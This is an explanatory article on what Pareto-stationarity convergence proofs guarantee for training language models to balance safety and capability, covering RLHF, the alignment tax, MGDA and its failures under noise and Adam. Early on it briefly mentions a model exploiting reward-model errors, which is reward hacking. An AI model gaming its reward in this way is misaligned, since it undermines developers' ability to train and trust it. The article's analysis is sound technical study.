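# What Pareto-stationarity guarantees tell us about safety-capability tradeoffs

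## What does it mean for a model to be on the safety-capability frontier?

The safety-capability frontier is the set of best achievable tradeoffs between a language model's safety and its capability, given a particular starting model, set of training data and amount of computing power. The idea comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of decisions that serve several goals at once, whose central concept is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It came to be applied to language models because developers want the same model to refuse to help build a bomb and to write correct code, and training a model to do one can make it worse at the other.

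Researchers have proposed training methods that treat safety and capability as separate goals. They have proved that several of these methods converge to a "Pareto stationary" point, roughly a point where no small adjustment improves every goal at once. Judging how useful such a proof is requires some background on how language models learn and how researchers measure safety and capability.

### How a language model learns

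A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, which researchers write together as θ. Given any text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data. In pre-training, the long first stage, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11. Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) by Zeng, Viano and colleagues.

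The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, and repeats this many thousands of times:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters. We can use it to find which direction reduces the loss, but not how far the loss would keep falling or whether it is lower somewhere else. The updates stop where the gradient is zero, which for a neural network need not be where the loss is lowest.

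Fine-tuning continues this process from a pre-trained model, on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict those responses token by token. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the written response is a polite apology with a new deadline. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. A labeller compares the polite reply with one that tells the student just to say they were busy, and marks the polite one as better.

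*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect labellers' comparisons of responses, and use them to train a reward model. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Its loss is −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 means that a labeller is equally likely to prefer either response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one.

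If developers maximise the learned reward and nothing else, the language model may come to exploit the reward model's errors, a danger that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for adding a penalty. The model in training, π, then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π₀ is the starting model and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. The coefficient β is the price of drift. In the ideal solution, which Zeng and colleagues derive, each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), after rescaling so that everything sums to one. Take two responses that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the better response ends up 2.7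 times as likely as the other; with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times. Whoever sets β has thus already chosen a compromise, between reward and resemblance to the starting model, before the question of safety against capability comes up.

### How safety and capability become numbers

In this literature, "safety" and "capability" can each mean a training loss, a reward-model score or a benchmark score. A safety loss might measure how low a probability the model assigns to a set of example refusals. A safety reward is another network's estimate of how labellers would judge a response. A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers run on the finished model, such as one measuring the share of harmful requests it refuses or of programming problems it solves. Convergence proofs concern the losses or average rewards that the optimiser works on, while researchers usually measure benchmark scores only after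 training.

These numbers can move in different directions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. In the supervised stage, the model's loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after one pass through the demonstrations. They still trained for 16 passes because the extra training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings.

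Reward models are also noisy measures to optimise hard against. Those of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and of other labellers 69.6% of the time. That may be close to the best possible, since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Even studies of how optimisation goes wrong often do without human feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set-up, due to Gao and colleagues, in which a larger "gold" reward model replaces it, so "true" quality is also a model's output.

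Benchmark scores are also approximations, because they depend heavily on how the model is prompted. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt requested a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It is not obvious which result should count as the model's safety score. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but raters liked its output least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or degenerate responses. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that formatting details changed capability scores on Lambada, a word-prediction test, far more than the alignment technique under study did.

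Training and evaluation can also have different priorities. During InstructGPT's training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An optimiser that balanced the training objectives perfectly would therefore have balanced something other than what the evaluation measured.

### Five models and a frontier

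In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes one base model five times, with the same data and computing budget but different settings, and tests each resulting model on a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark. Both benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A model's pair of scores is its operating point.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Models that dominate it | Status among the five |
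|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | none | Pareto optimal |
| B | 80 | 72 | none | Pareto optimal |
| C | 92 | 55 | none | Pareto optimal |
| D | 80 | 65 | B | only weakly Pareto optimal |
| E | 70 | 60 | B and D | neither |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An objective is any quantity that training is meant to improve. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states the definitions for losses, where smaller is better, so the inequalities are reversed here. B dominates D because the two are equally safe and B is seven points more capable. B also dominates E because it is both safer and more capable. Neither A nor E dominates the other, because A is 20 points more capable but 10 points less safe. Dominance does not weigh a gain on one objective against a loss on another, so this holds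 even though many people would accept that trade.

A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no attainable model is better on every objective. A, B and C are Pareto optimal, so they are also weakly Pareto optimal. D is only weakly Pareto optimal, because no model in the table beats it on both scores, but B is just as safe and scores seven points higher on capability. The distinction matters because some theorems in this field guarantee only weak Pareto optimality.

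The frontier is the set of operating points that Pareto optimal models reach. If these five were the only attainable models, it would consist of (60, 80), (80, 72) and (92, 55). In practice, other models are always attainable. A sixth run that scored (85, 75) would dominate B, which would mean B was never on the frontier. No finite number of worse models can show that a model is on the frontier, because a single better one would rule it out. The frontier also depends on the base model, dataset and budget, and a stronger base model might produce a model that dominates all five.

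Being on the frontier also doesn't mean that a model is safe or useful. Model A is Pareto optimal with a safety score of 60. A model with no safety training can be Pareto optimal if no attainable model matches its capability, and so can a model that refuses nearly every request if no safer one exists. Which frontier point is best depends on the use. Chen and colleagues contrast a customer-service application, which might emphasise harmlessness, with an educational tool, which might put reasoning and factual accuracy first.

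The simplest way to express such a preference is a weighted sum, which the literature also calls linear scalarization. The developer picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and looks for the model with the highest value of

w × safety + (1 − w) × capability

With w = 0.2, A scores highest, at 76.0 against 73.6 for B and 62.4 for C. B scores highest with w = 0.5, and C with w = 0.8. No choice of w selects D or E. The same method can be used in training by adding the losses together with fixed weights and running ordinary gradient descent on the total. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, point out that standard regularisation is already a weighted sum, because it adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss.

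RLHF also maximises a weighted sum, with reward as one term and the KL penalty as another. InstructGPT had a third term, with its own coefficient γ, that kept the model good at predicting ordinary pre-training text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient β instead reduced reward a lot and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension tests, whereas a suitable γ reversed the losses on both with little loss of reward. The choice of terms mattered at least as much as their weights. A multi-objective optimiser, the kind of method that comes with a Pareto-stationarity proof, drops the fixed weights and uses each objective's gradient or loss separately to set the update at every step.

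### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the capability given up for safety. Wiktionary's earliest quotation for the term comes from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell and colleagues tested for an alignment tax in 2021 by running language models on benchmarks with and without a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the term to the benchmark losses that RLHF had caused in InstructGPT, and worried that a tax of this kind "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable".

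The word has since been used more broadly. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance from the expense of alignment work and the delay before release. Only lost performance is relevant to the frontier. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observes that the tax is usually measured as a benchmark score before alignment minus the score after it. By that measure, D's tax in the table is seven points higher than B's, although the two are equally safe, so the extra seven points result from how D was trained and were not necessary for its level of safety.

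A developer choosing a training method wants to know how safe and how capable the resulting model will be, and whether another method could have produced a model that dominates it. A Pareto-stationarity proof shows that, where training converges, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. The best-known method with such a proof is the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). Peitz and Hotegni write that it yields points of this kind but that "one usually cannot determine which one". How, if at all, does a zero weighted average of training gradients at one setting of the parameters relate to the model's test scores for safety and capability, and to the scores other models could have achieved?

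## What does a Pareto-stationarity guarantee say?

A setting of the parameters θ is Pareto stationary for the losses L₁, …, Lₘ if there are weights λ₁, …, λₘ, none of them negative and together summing to one, such that

λ₁∇L₁(θ) + … + λₘ∇Lₘ(θ) = 0

The definition requires only that some such weights exist. They need not match anyone's view of how much safety matters, and the safety loss might have a weight of 0.9, 0.01 or 0 at a given stationary point. With a single loss, the condition is that the gradient is zero. With a safety loss and a capability loss, it holds if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or if at least one of them is zero.

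*Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2026) proves that a point is Pareto stationary exactly when no direction lowers every loss at first order. "At first order" means that we estimate the change in a loss L from a small step v as ∇L·v, ignoring curvature.

### The shortest vector

MGDA turns this condition into a training method. Désidéri named it in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (2012). Hu and Yu note in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) that Mukai (1980) and Fliege and Svaiter (2000) had already found the same method.

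Suppose we add a small vector d to θ. We would like even the loss that gains least from the step to fall as far as possible, and we add a penalty to keep the step short:

minimise over d: maxᵢ ∇Lᵢ·d + ½‖d‖²

The largest of the numbers ∇Lᵢ·d is also the largest weighted average of them, because an average never exceeds its largest entry, and putting all the weight on that entry reaches it. We can therefore replace the maximum over losses with a maximum over weights. The resulting expression is convex in d and linear in the weights, which allows us to swap the order and minimise over d first. Write g(λ) for the weighted average of the gradients. For fixed weights the best step is d = −g(λ), and the expression then equals −½‖g(λ)‖². All that remains is to choose the weights that make this as large as possible, which are the ones that make g(λ) as short as possible:

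minimise over λ: ‖λ₁∇L₁ + … + λₘ∇Lₘ‖

The weighted averages of the gradients form their convex hull, which for two losses is the line segment between the two gradients. MGDA finds the shortest vector g in the hull and steps along −g.

If g is zero, the point is Pareto stationary. Otherwise −g lowers every loss. To see why, take any one gradient ∇Lᵢ and move a fraction t of the way from g towards it. The new vector is still in the hull, so it cannot be shorter than g:

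‖g + t(∇Lᵢ − g)‖² ≥ ‖g‖²

If we expand the left side, cancel ‖g‖², divide by t and let t shrink to zero, we get ∇Lᵢ·g ≥ ‖g‖². To first order, a step of −ηg therefore lowers every loss by at least η‖g‖².

For two losses there is a closed formula, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, restate. The weight on the safety gradient s, when c is the capability gradient, is

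(c − s)·c / ‖c − s‖²

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Take s = (4, 1) and c = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. The formula gives the safety gradient a weight of 0.2, the shortest vector is (0, 1), and a step of size η lowers both losses by about η. Uniform weighting would step along (1.5, 1) instead, which lowers the safety loss by about 7η but raises the capability loss by 0.5η.

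### The convergence theorem

The length of the shortest vector, ‖g‖, measures how far a point is from being Pareto stationary. Sampaio calls it the Pareto stationarity gap, and convergence proofs in this field show that it shrinks towards zero. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) proved the standard theorem for MGDA in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*.

They assume that the gradients do not change too abruptly: for some constant C, moving the parameters a distance r changes no gradient by more than C·r. At least one loss must have a lower bound, as losses of the form −log p do. The method must also test each step before taking it. It tries a step size of 1 and keeps halving until every loss falls by at least a fraction β of what its gradient predicts. Under these assumptions,

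smallest ‖g‖ in the first T steps ≤ √( (F₀ − F_min) / (M·T) )

Here F₀ is the highest starting value among the losses that have a lower bound, and F_min is the lowest of those bounds. M is β/2 times the smallest step size the halving can produce, which is the lesser of 1 and (1 − β)/(2C).

The proof uses the fact that each step lowers every loss by at least M‖g‖². A loss with a lower bound can fall by at most F₀ − F_min in total, so the values of ‖g‖² over all T steps add up to at most (F₀ − F_min)/M. The smallest value is at most their average, which is at most (F₀ − F_min)/(MT).

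With β = 0.5, C = 10 and losses that can fall by at most 2, the bound on the gap is 0.18 after 10,000 steps. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 3.2 million steps. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate as for ordinary gradient descent on one non-convex loss. Sampaio proves that no deterministic method that relies on loss values and gradients can improve on this rate in the worst case. So by this measure, having several losses doesn't slow convergence.

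The theorem bounds the smallest gap reached during training, which may not be the gap at the last step. It also assumes exact gradients, whereas language-model training estimates them from small random batches. Most importantly for a developer, it doesn't bound the final losses. A gap of 0.001 means the gradients nearly cancel, but the safety loss could be 0.1 or 10.

### When a stationary point is optimal

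By Mukai's lemma, which Hu and Yu restate, every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse depends on the shape of the losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, which rules out separate valleys of different depths. It is strictly convex if the line stays above the graph everywhere between its ends. If all the losses are strictly convex, every Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal. If they are only convex, every Pareto stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal.

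Every Pareto optimal point is stationary, even without convexity. This follows from the previous derivation, because at a point that is not stationary, the MGDA direction lowers every loss, so a small enough step reaches a point that dominates the original. Sampaio gives a slightly stronger result, that even weakly Pareto optimal points must be stationary.

Suppose the losses are convex and their gradients cancel at a point when weighted by λ. The weighted sum of the losses is also convex and has zero gradient there, so the point is its global minimizer. No other point can be better on every loss, because its weighted sum would be smaller. Another point could still match this one on every loss with a positive weight and beat it on a loss with zero weight. If all the weights are positive, this cannot happen and the point is fully Pareto optimal. It also cannot happen if the losses are strictly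 convex, because the weighted sum then has only one minimizer.

Hu and Yu constructed an example in which the zero weights do a lot of damage. There are four parameters and three convex losses:

L₁ = w₀² + w₁²
L₂ = w₀² + w₂²
L₃ = w₀² + w₃²

Setting all four parameters to zero brings every loss to zero, and this is the only Pareto optimal point. A point is Pareto stationary whenever w₀ and at least one of the other three parameters are zero, so there are infinitely many stationary points. At (0, 0, 100, 100), for example, the losses are 0, 10,000 and 10,000. The gradient of L₁ is zero there, so MGDA can put all the weight on L₁, and it stops. The point is weakly Pareto optimal because no point has L₁ below 0. This remains true if we replace 100 with any other number.

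*Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Le and Ta, 2024) traces this failure to shrinking gradients. As the gradient of one loss approaches zero, so does the shortest vector in the hull, and MGDA slows to a halt even if another loss could still fall a long way. Le and Ta propose a modified method, MGDA++, and prove that it reaches full Pareto optimality for two smooth, convex losses. Hu and Yu's remedy groups the parameters according to which losses depend on them and requires the gradients to cancel within each group separately. In their example, this leaves only the optimal point. It is unlikely to help much with language models, because the procedure merges any parameters that the same two losses share, and nearly every parameter in a standard language model affects both safety and capability. With everything in one group, the condition is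 the same as ordinary Pareto stationarity.

The losses of neural networks are rarely convex, as Hu and Yu point out, so only the first half of the lemma applies to them, and stationarity is just a necessary condition. If a model's gap is clearly above zero, the model is not on the frontier for the training losses, but a gap of zero doesn't mean that it is.

### An example with two valleys

A model with just two parameters is enough to show what the missing half of the lemma can cost. The parameters are w (no longer a weight) and u, and the losses are

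safety loss = (w − 1)² + h(u)
capability loss = (w + 1)² + h(u)
where h(u) = (u² − 1)² + 0.2u

The parameter w controls the tradeoff, since safety is best at w = 1 and capability at w = −1. The parameter u affects both losses equally, as a skill needed for both objectives might. The function h has two valleys, a deeper one near u = −1.02, where h is about −0.20, and a shallower one near u = 0.97, where h is about 0.20. A ridge near u = 0.05, where h is about 1.0, separates them.

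With weight λ on safety and 1 − λ on capability, the average of the two gradients is

( 2(w + 1 − 2λ), h′(u) )

The first entry is zero when λ = (w + 1)/2. Since λ ranges from 0 to 1, w ranges from −1 to 1. The second entry is zero at three values of u, which correspond to the bottoms of the two valleys and the top of the ridge. The stationary points therefore form three line segments, one for each of these values.

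In the deeper valley, all the stationary points are Pareto optimal. Leaving out h, which is the same for all of them, their safety and capability losses range from (0, 4) at w = 1, through (1, 1) at w = 0, to (4, 0) at w = −1. A proof that training converges to a Pareto stationary point is consistent with all of these outcomes, including w = −1, where the safety loss is the highest on this frontier.

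No stationary point in the shallower valley is Pareto optimal, because the point with the same w in the deeper valley has a loss about 0.40 lower on both objectives. Small steps can't reveal this, because the path to the deeper valley crosses the ridge. The size of the difference is also arbitrary, since multiplying h by 100 raises it to 40 without moving any stationary point. On the ridge, even a tiny change in u lowers both losses, but the slope at the top is zero, so those points count as stationary too.

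This is a special case of a construction in Sampaio's proofs, where he takes any single function and adds a separate quadratic term to it for each objective. He also shows that if the losses were convex, the amount by which another point could improve all of them at once would be at most the stationarity gap times a certain distance in parameter space. Here the gap in the shallower valley is zero, but another point is better on both losses by 0.40.

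Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Both gradients have the same second entry, h′(u), and so does every weighted average of them. A method that steps along such an average therefore moves u downhill from wherever it began, whether the weights are fixed or recomputed at every step. If the steps are small, a run that starts with u above 0.05 ends in the shallower valley.

### Which methods share the guarantee

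If one loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and putting all the weight on it satisfies the definition. A model trained only on capability until the gradient vanishes is therefore Pareto stationary for safety and capability, and so is a model trained only on safety until it reaches a minimum of the safety loss. Zhou and colleagues use this case to explain weak optimality. Every minimum of one loss is weakly Pareto optimal, but if there are several, only those where the other loss is lowest are Pareto optimal. They add that earlier papers do not separate the two notions, and that their own does not either. The difference could be large in safety training. If the safety loss covers only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything may minimise it just as well as one that refuses only what it should.

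Gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum also has this guarantee. It drives the gradient of the sum towards zero, and that gradient is a weighted average of the separate gradients. The stationarity gap is the length of the shortest such average, so it is never larger than the length of the sum's gradient. Sampaio uses this inequality to get upper bounds for the multi-objective problem from ordinary single-loss methods.

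Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, worked out how widely the guarantee holds. In one of their main theorems, an update rule has to meet two conditions. Its direction d must be a weighted average of the gradients, and d must have a non-negative dot product with each of them, so that a step along −d raises no loss at first order. Their proof tracks the plain total of the losses, F. Since no dot product is negative and no weight λᵢ exceeds one,

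d·∇F = Σ d·∇Lᵢ ≥ Σ λᵢ d·∇Lᵢ = ‖d‖²

Each step therefore lowers F by an amount proportional to ‖d‖², and because F has a lower bound, ‖d‖ approaches zero at the usual 1/√T rate. The gap is never larger than ‖d‖, so it approaches zero too. A more general version of the theorem also covers rules that sometimes raise a loss, such as the fixed weighted sum. The table shows how the analysis applies to eight rules, most of which come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks.

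| Update rule | How it combines the gradients | 1/√T guarantee | Can a small step raise a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Averages them with constant weights | Yes | Yes |
| MGDA | Takes the shortest vector in the convex hull | Yes | No |
| Nash-MTL | Maximises the product of the losses' first-order gains | Yes | No |
| UPGrad | Projects each gradient onto the directions that conflict with none, then averages | Yes | No |
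| CAGrad | Maximises the smallest gain while staying near the average gradient | Yes | Yes, if its radius setting is below 1 |
| PCGrad | Projects each gradient away from those it conflicts with, in a single pass, then averages | Proved for two losses | Not with two losses; possible with three or more |
| IMTL-G | Aims for equal projections onto all the gradients | No proof | Yes |
| Random weighting | Draws new weights at every step | No proof | Yes |

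PCGrad, the best-known form of gradient surgery, is the same as UPGrad when there are two losses, so the guarantee covers it for one safety loss and one capability loss. With three or more losses, PCGrad's result can depend on the order of the projections, and Hu and colleagues give an example with three gradients where its combined direction conflicts with one of them. Random weighting has no guarantee because, even at a Pareto stationary point, the next random weights will almost always produce a non-zero step unless every gradient is zero.

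A fixed weighted sum of the losses has the same guarantee, so a proof of convergence to Pareto stationarity is no reason to prefer a multi-objective optimiser. The proof does exclude rules that might never converge or might stop where some direction would still lower every loss at first order, but it can't be used to rank the rules that have the guarantee.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how much such rules can differ. They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using one loss for prediction errors and two for unfairness between groups. The first unfairness measure is the difference between the groups in how often the network recognises actual high earners, and the second is the difference in how often it mislabels other people as high earners. The stationarity gap went to zero both for MGDA and for DualProj, a rule that averages the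 gradients and then projects the average onto the non-conflicting directions. MGDA reached 75.7% accuracy with differences of 61.0 and 7.6 percentage points. DualProj reached 79.0%, with differences of 54.0 and 6.2, so it did better on all three measures, which the stationarity gaps alone would not have shown. However, training used smoothed versions of the unfairness measures, so DualProj may not have done better on all the losses used in training. Hu and colleagues also meant the experiment to check convergence, not to rank the rules.

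In their second, more extreme experiment, ten participants jointly trained an image classifier, each with their own loss, while an attacker added a gradient almost exactly opposite to one participant's. Two opposite gradients can always cancel, so the shortest vector was close to zero whatever the parameters were, and MGDA made little progress. Its test accuracy was 21%, compared with 54% without the attacker. Capping the weight that any single gradient could receive raised accuracy to about 52%. Under attack, a model that had learned very little was already close to Pareto stationary for the gradients MGDA was combining.

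### What exact MGDA adds

Unlike a weighted sum, MGDA can guarantee that no training loss ends above its starting value. The method of Fliege and colleagues does this by accepting only steps that lower every loss. With exact gradients, a constant step size of at most 1/C gives the same guarantee without testing each step. According to Hu and colleagues, UPGrad and Nash-MTL can also keep every loss from rising if the steps are small enough.

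We can see the difference in the two-valley example by running both methods with small steps from w = 0.8 and u = 0.5.

| | w | u | Safety loss | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.90 |
| End of MGDA | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 3.44 |
| End of uniform weighting | 0 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

MGDA lowers both losses by about 0.47. Uniform weighting lowers the capability loss much more but raises the safety loss by 0.50. Neither result dominates the other, and both are in the shallower valley, with each loss about 0.40 higher than it could be.

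For a developer who starts from a capable model, this property is the closest the theory comes to ruling out an alignment tax. If the capability loss tracks the abilities that matter, safety training with exact MGDA won't reduce them. This is an advantage when any drop from the starting model's capability would be unacceptable.

It also limits how much safety the method can achieve. In the example, MGDA never moves w, because for any w between −1 and 1 it can choose weights that cancel the first entry of the gradient. The final tradeoff is therefore the same as the starting model's. If that model had been at w = −1, where capability is best, MGDA would have left the safety loss at 4 plus h. Uniform weighting would have lowered it to 1 plus h while raising the capability loss by only a third as much. A developer might accept that exchange, but exact MGDA cannot make it, because none of its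 steps may raise the capability loss.

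## Does the guarantee hold under mini-batches, Adam and held-out data?

The convergence theorem for MGDA covers exact gradients, plain gradient steps and training losses. However, developers usually fine-tune language models with small random batches (mini-batches) and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. They also care about prompts outside the training data.

### Noisy weights times noisy gradients

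The average of the mini-batch gradient over all possible batches equals the exact gradient. If the weights are fixed, the average step therefore equals the step computed from exact gradients. But MGDA computes its weights from the gradients, so a batch with an unusual safety gradient also gets an unusual safety weight. Because the weights and gradients vary together, the average of their product differs from the product of their averages, and the average step can point in a different direction from the exact-gradient step.

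Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, constructed a problem in which it points the wrong way. There are two parameters, x between −1 and 1 and y ≥ 0. The exact losses are (x + 3)² + y² + 8 and (x − 3)² + y² + 8, so the Pareto optimal points are those with y = 0. Each noisy gradient takes one of two values with equal probability. At x = 0 and y = 0.4, they are:

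| | Exact gradient | Noisy gradient, short | Noisy gradient, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 1 | (6, 0.8) | (2, −3.2) | (10, 4.8) |
| Loss 2 | (−6, 0.8) | (−2, −3.2) | (−10, 4.8) |

With exact gradients, MGDA's shortest vector is (0, 0.8), and a step against it lowers y, as it should. With noisy gradients, the shortest vector is (0, −3.2) if both gradients are short and (0, 4.8) if both are long. If one is short and the other long, MGDA gives the short one a weight of 0.76, and the shortest vector's second entry is −1.29. When the two draws are independent, all four combinations are equally likely, and the second entry averages about −0.25. The average step therefore raises y, and with it both losses. This happens because MGDA gives more weight to the shorter gradient, and here the short gradients push y up. Uniform weights don't depend on gradient length, so the average step still lowers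 y.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove that MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all fail to converge to a Pareto optimal point on one convex problem. They designed the problem's noise to make the failure easy to see, but also observed the failure with ordinary Gaussian noise.

Their remedy is to average the weights over time:

new weights = a × previous weights + (1 − a) × weights just computed

The bias shrinks with the variance of the weights, and setting a close to 1 keeps that variance small. If a rises towards 1 on a suitable schedule while the learning rate falls, the method provably converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one loss. The proof assumes that the losses and gradients are bounded. Late in training the weights barely change, so the repaired method behaves much like a fixed weighted sum, except that the training run set the weights rather than a developer.

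The researchers tested the remedy on a network that classifies two overlapping handwritten digits. When they cut the batch size from 8 to 2, plain MGDA's final losses on the two digits rose from 0.44 and 0.54 to 0.71 and 0.81. With averaged weights, the losses rose only from 0.24 and 0.35 to 0.28 and 0.40. Smaller batches are noisier, so we would expect this pattern if the bias were to blame. In their main comparison on the same task, averaging improved MGDA's accuracy by less than half a percentage point on each digit.

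### The price of noise

Other methods also remove the bias. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023) points out that the first stochastic version of MGDA needed batches that grew in proportion to the step number, which is impractical for a long run. Double sampling needs less computation. MGDA's weights depend on dot products between gradients, and noise inflates the dot product of a gradient with itself, because errors of either sign have positive squares. Double sampling computes the two factors from independent batches, so their errors cancel on average.

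*MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyses MGDA with double sampling under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs. The standard theorem assumes that the rate at which gradients change is at most a constant C. In an image-segmentation network, the researchers found that this rate rose with the size of the gradient, so they allow the limit to rise too. They also drop the assumption that gradients are bounded. The table shows how the number of samples in their proofs grows as ε, the target for the stationarity gap, gets smaller.

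| Guarantee | Exact gradients | Mini-batches |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of ε, with steps close to MGDA's exact direction on average | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ |
| Gap of ε, with every step close to that direction | ε⁻¹¹ | ε⁻¹⁷ |

Reducing the gap tenfold thus takes 100 times as many samples with exact gradients and 10,000 times as many with mini-batches. Requiring every step to stay close to MGDA's direction raises the mini-batch figure to 10¹⁷. These are upper bounds, so a real run may need far fewer samples. But a developer who wants to avoid an alignment tax has reason to care about the second row, because exact MGDA keeps the capability loss from rising only if every step goes in the right direction.

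### How Adam can reverse an improvement

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its update is

θ ← θ − η m / √v

Adam takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large or erratic. With a multi-objective optimiser, it receives the combined direction instead of a single gradient.

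Suppose the safety gradient is (3, −1) and the capability gradient is (0, 2). The shortest vector in their convex hull is (1, 1), and a small step of −η(1, 1) lowers both losses by about 2η. Now suppose m is also (1, 1), but the first coordinate has fluctuated more, so √v is (4, 1). Adam then steps by −η(0.25, 1). The capability loss still falls by about 2η, but the safety loss rises by about 0.25η.

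*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary condition for such a reversal. In the dot product of the safety gradient with (1, 1), the positive part is 3 and the negative part is 1, so rescaling can cancel or reverse the improvement only if the largest scale is at least 3/1 = 3 times the smallest. Adam's scales in trained networks often differ by several orders of magnitude, so this condition is easy to meet. Whether a reversal then happens depends on which coordinates have the large scales.

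With a single loss, a small step along the negative gradient still lowers the loss after each coordinate is rescaled by a positive factor. Adam therefore disrupts a fixed weighted sum less than it disrupts MGDA, since the total still falls at first order if Adam's momentum average m is close to the current gradient. Rescaling doesn't create new stationary points for MGDA either, because a zero vector stays zero. But MGDA's small steps are no longer guaranteed to lower all the losses, and its convergence proof depends on that guarantee.

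Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two quadratic losses with two parameters. The multi-objective method's update was designed to lower the first loss, but Adam's rescaling made the update raise it. They proposed metric-aware multi-objective Adam (MAdam), which tracks the products of the objectives' gradients in each coordinate, combines them using the current weights, and uses the result to rescale the direction before Adam receives it. This removed most of the reversal in the example. MAdam doesn't rule out reversals in general, because it still rescales the final step coordinate by coordinate.

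On the overlapping-digits task, MAdam raised average accuracy from about 94.1% to 95.1%, both for CAGrad and for an equally weighted sum. The sum has fixed weights and no mechanism for avoiding conflicts, so at least part of the gain may have little to do with protecting a multi-objective direction. MAdam made each step 12–19% slower on a robot-arm task, and with two objectives it stores three numbers per parameter in addition to Adam's usual two. Liu and colleagues tested it on vision, robotics, physics and medical-imaging tasks and left larger models to future work.

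Adam's running average of past gradients causes a separate problem. With the usual setting, the current direction contributes only about a tenth of that average. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect in a network that labels street scenes and estimates depth. The multi-objective method FairGrad produced directions that conflicted with neither task, but the running average made the updates less aligned with both.

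Turning momentum off does not reliably solve the problem. The researchers scored each model by its average percentage shortfall from separately trained single-task models. Without momentum, MGDA's shortfall fell from 7.3% to 3.5% under Adam, but rose from 6.4% to 10.2% under AdamW, a close variant of Adam. Each figure averages three runs, and results varied widely between runs. Zhou, Cao and colleagues propose adjusting the momentum during training, and prove convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. Its size depends partly on how far the momentum term m lags behind the current direction.

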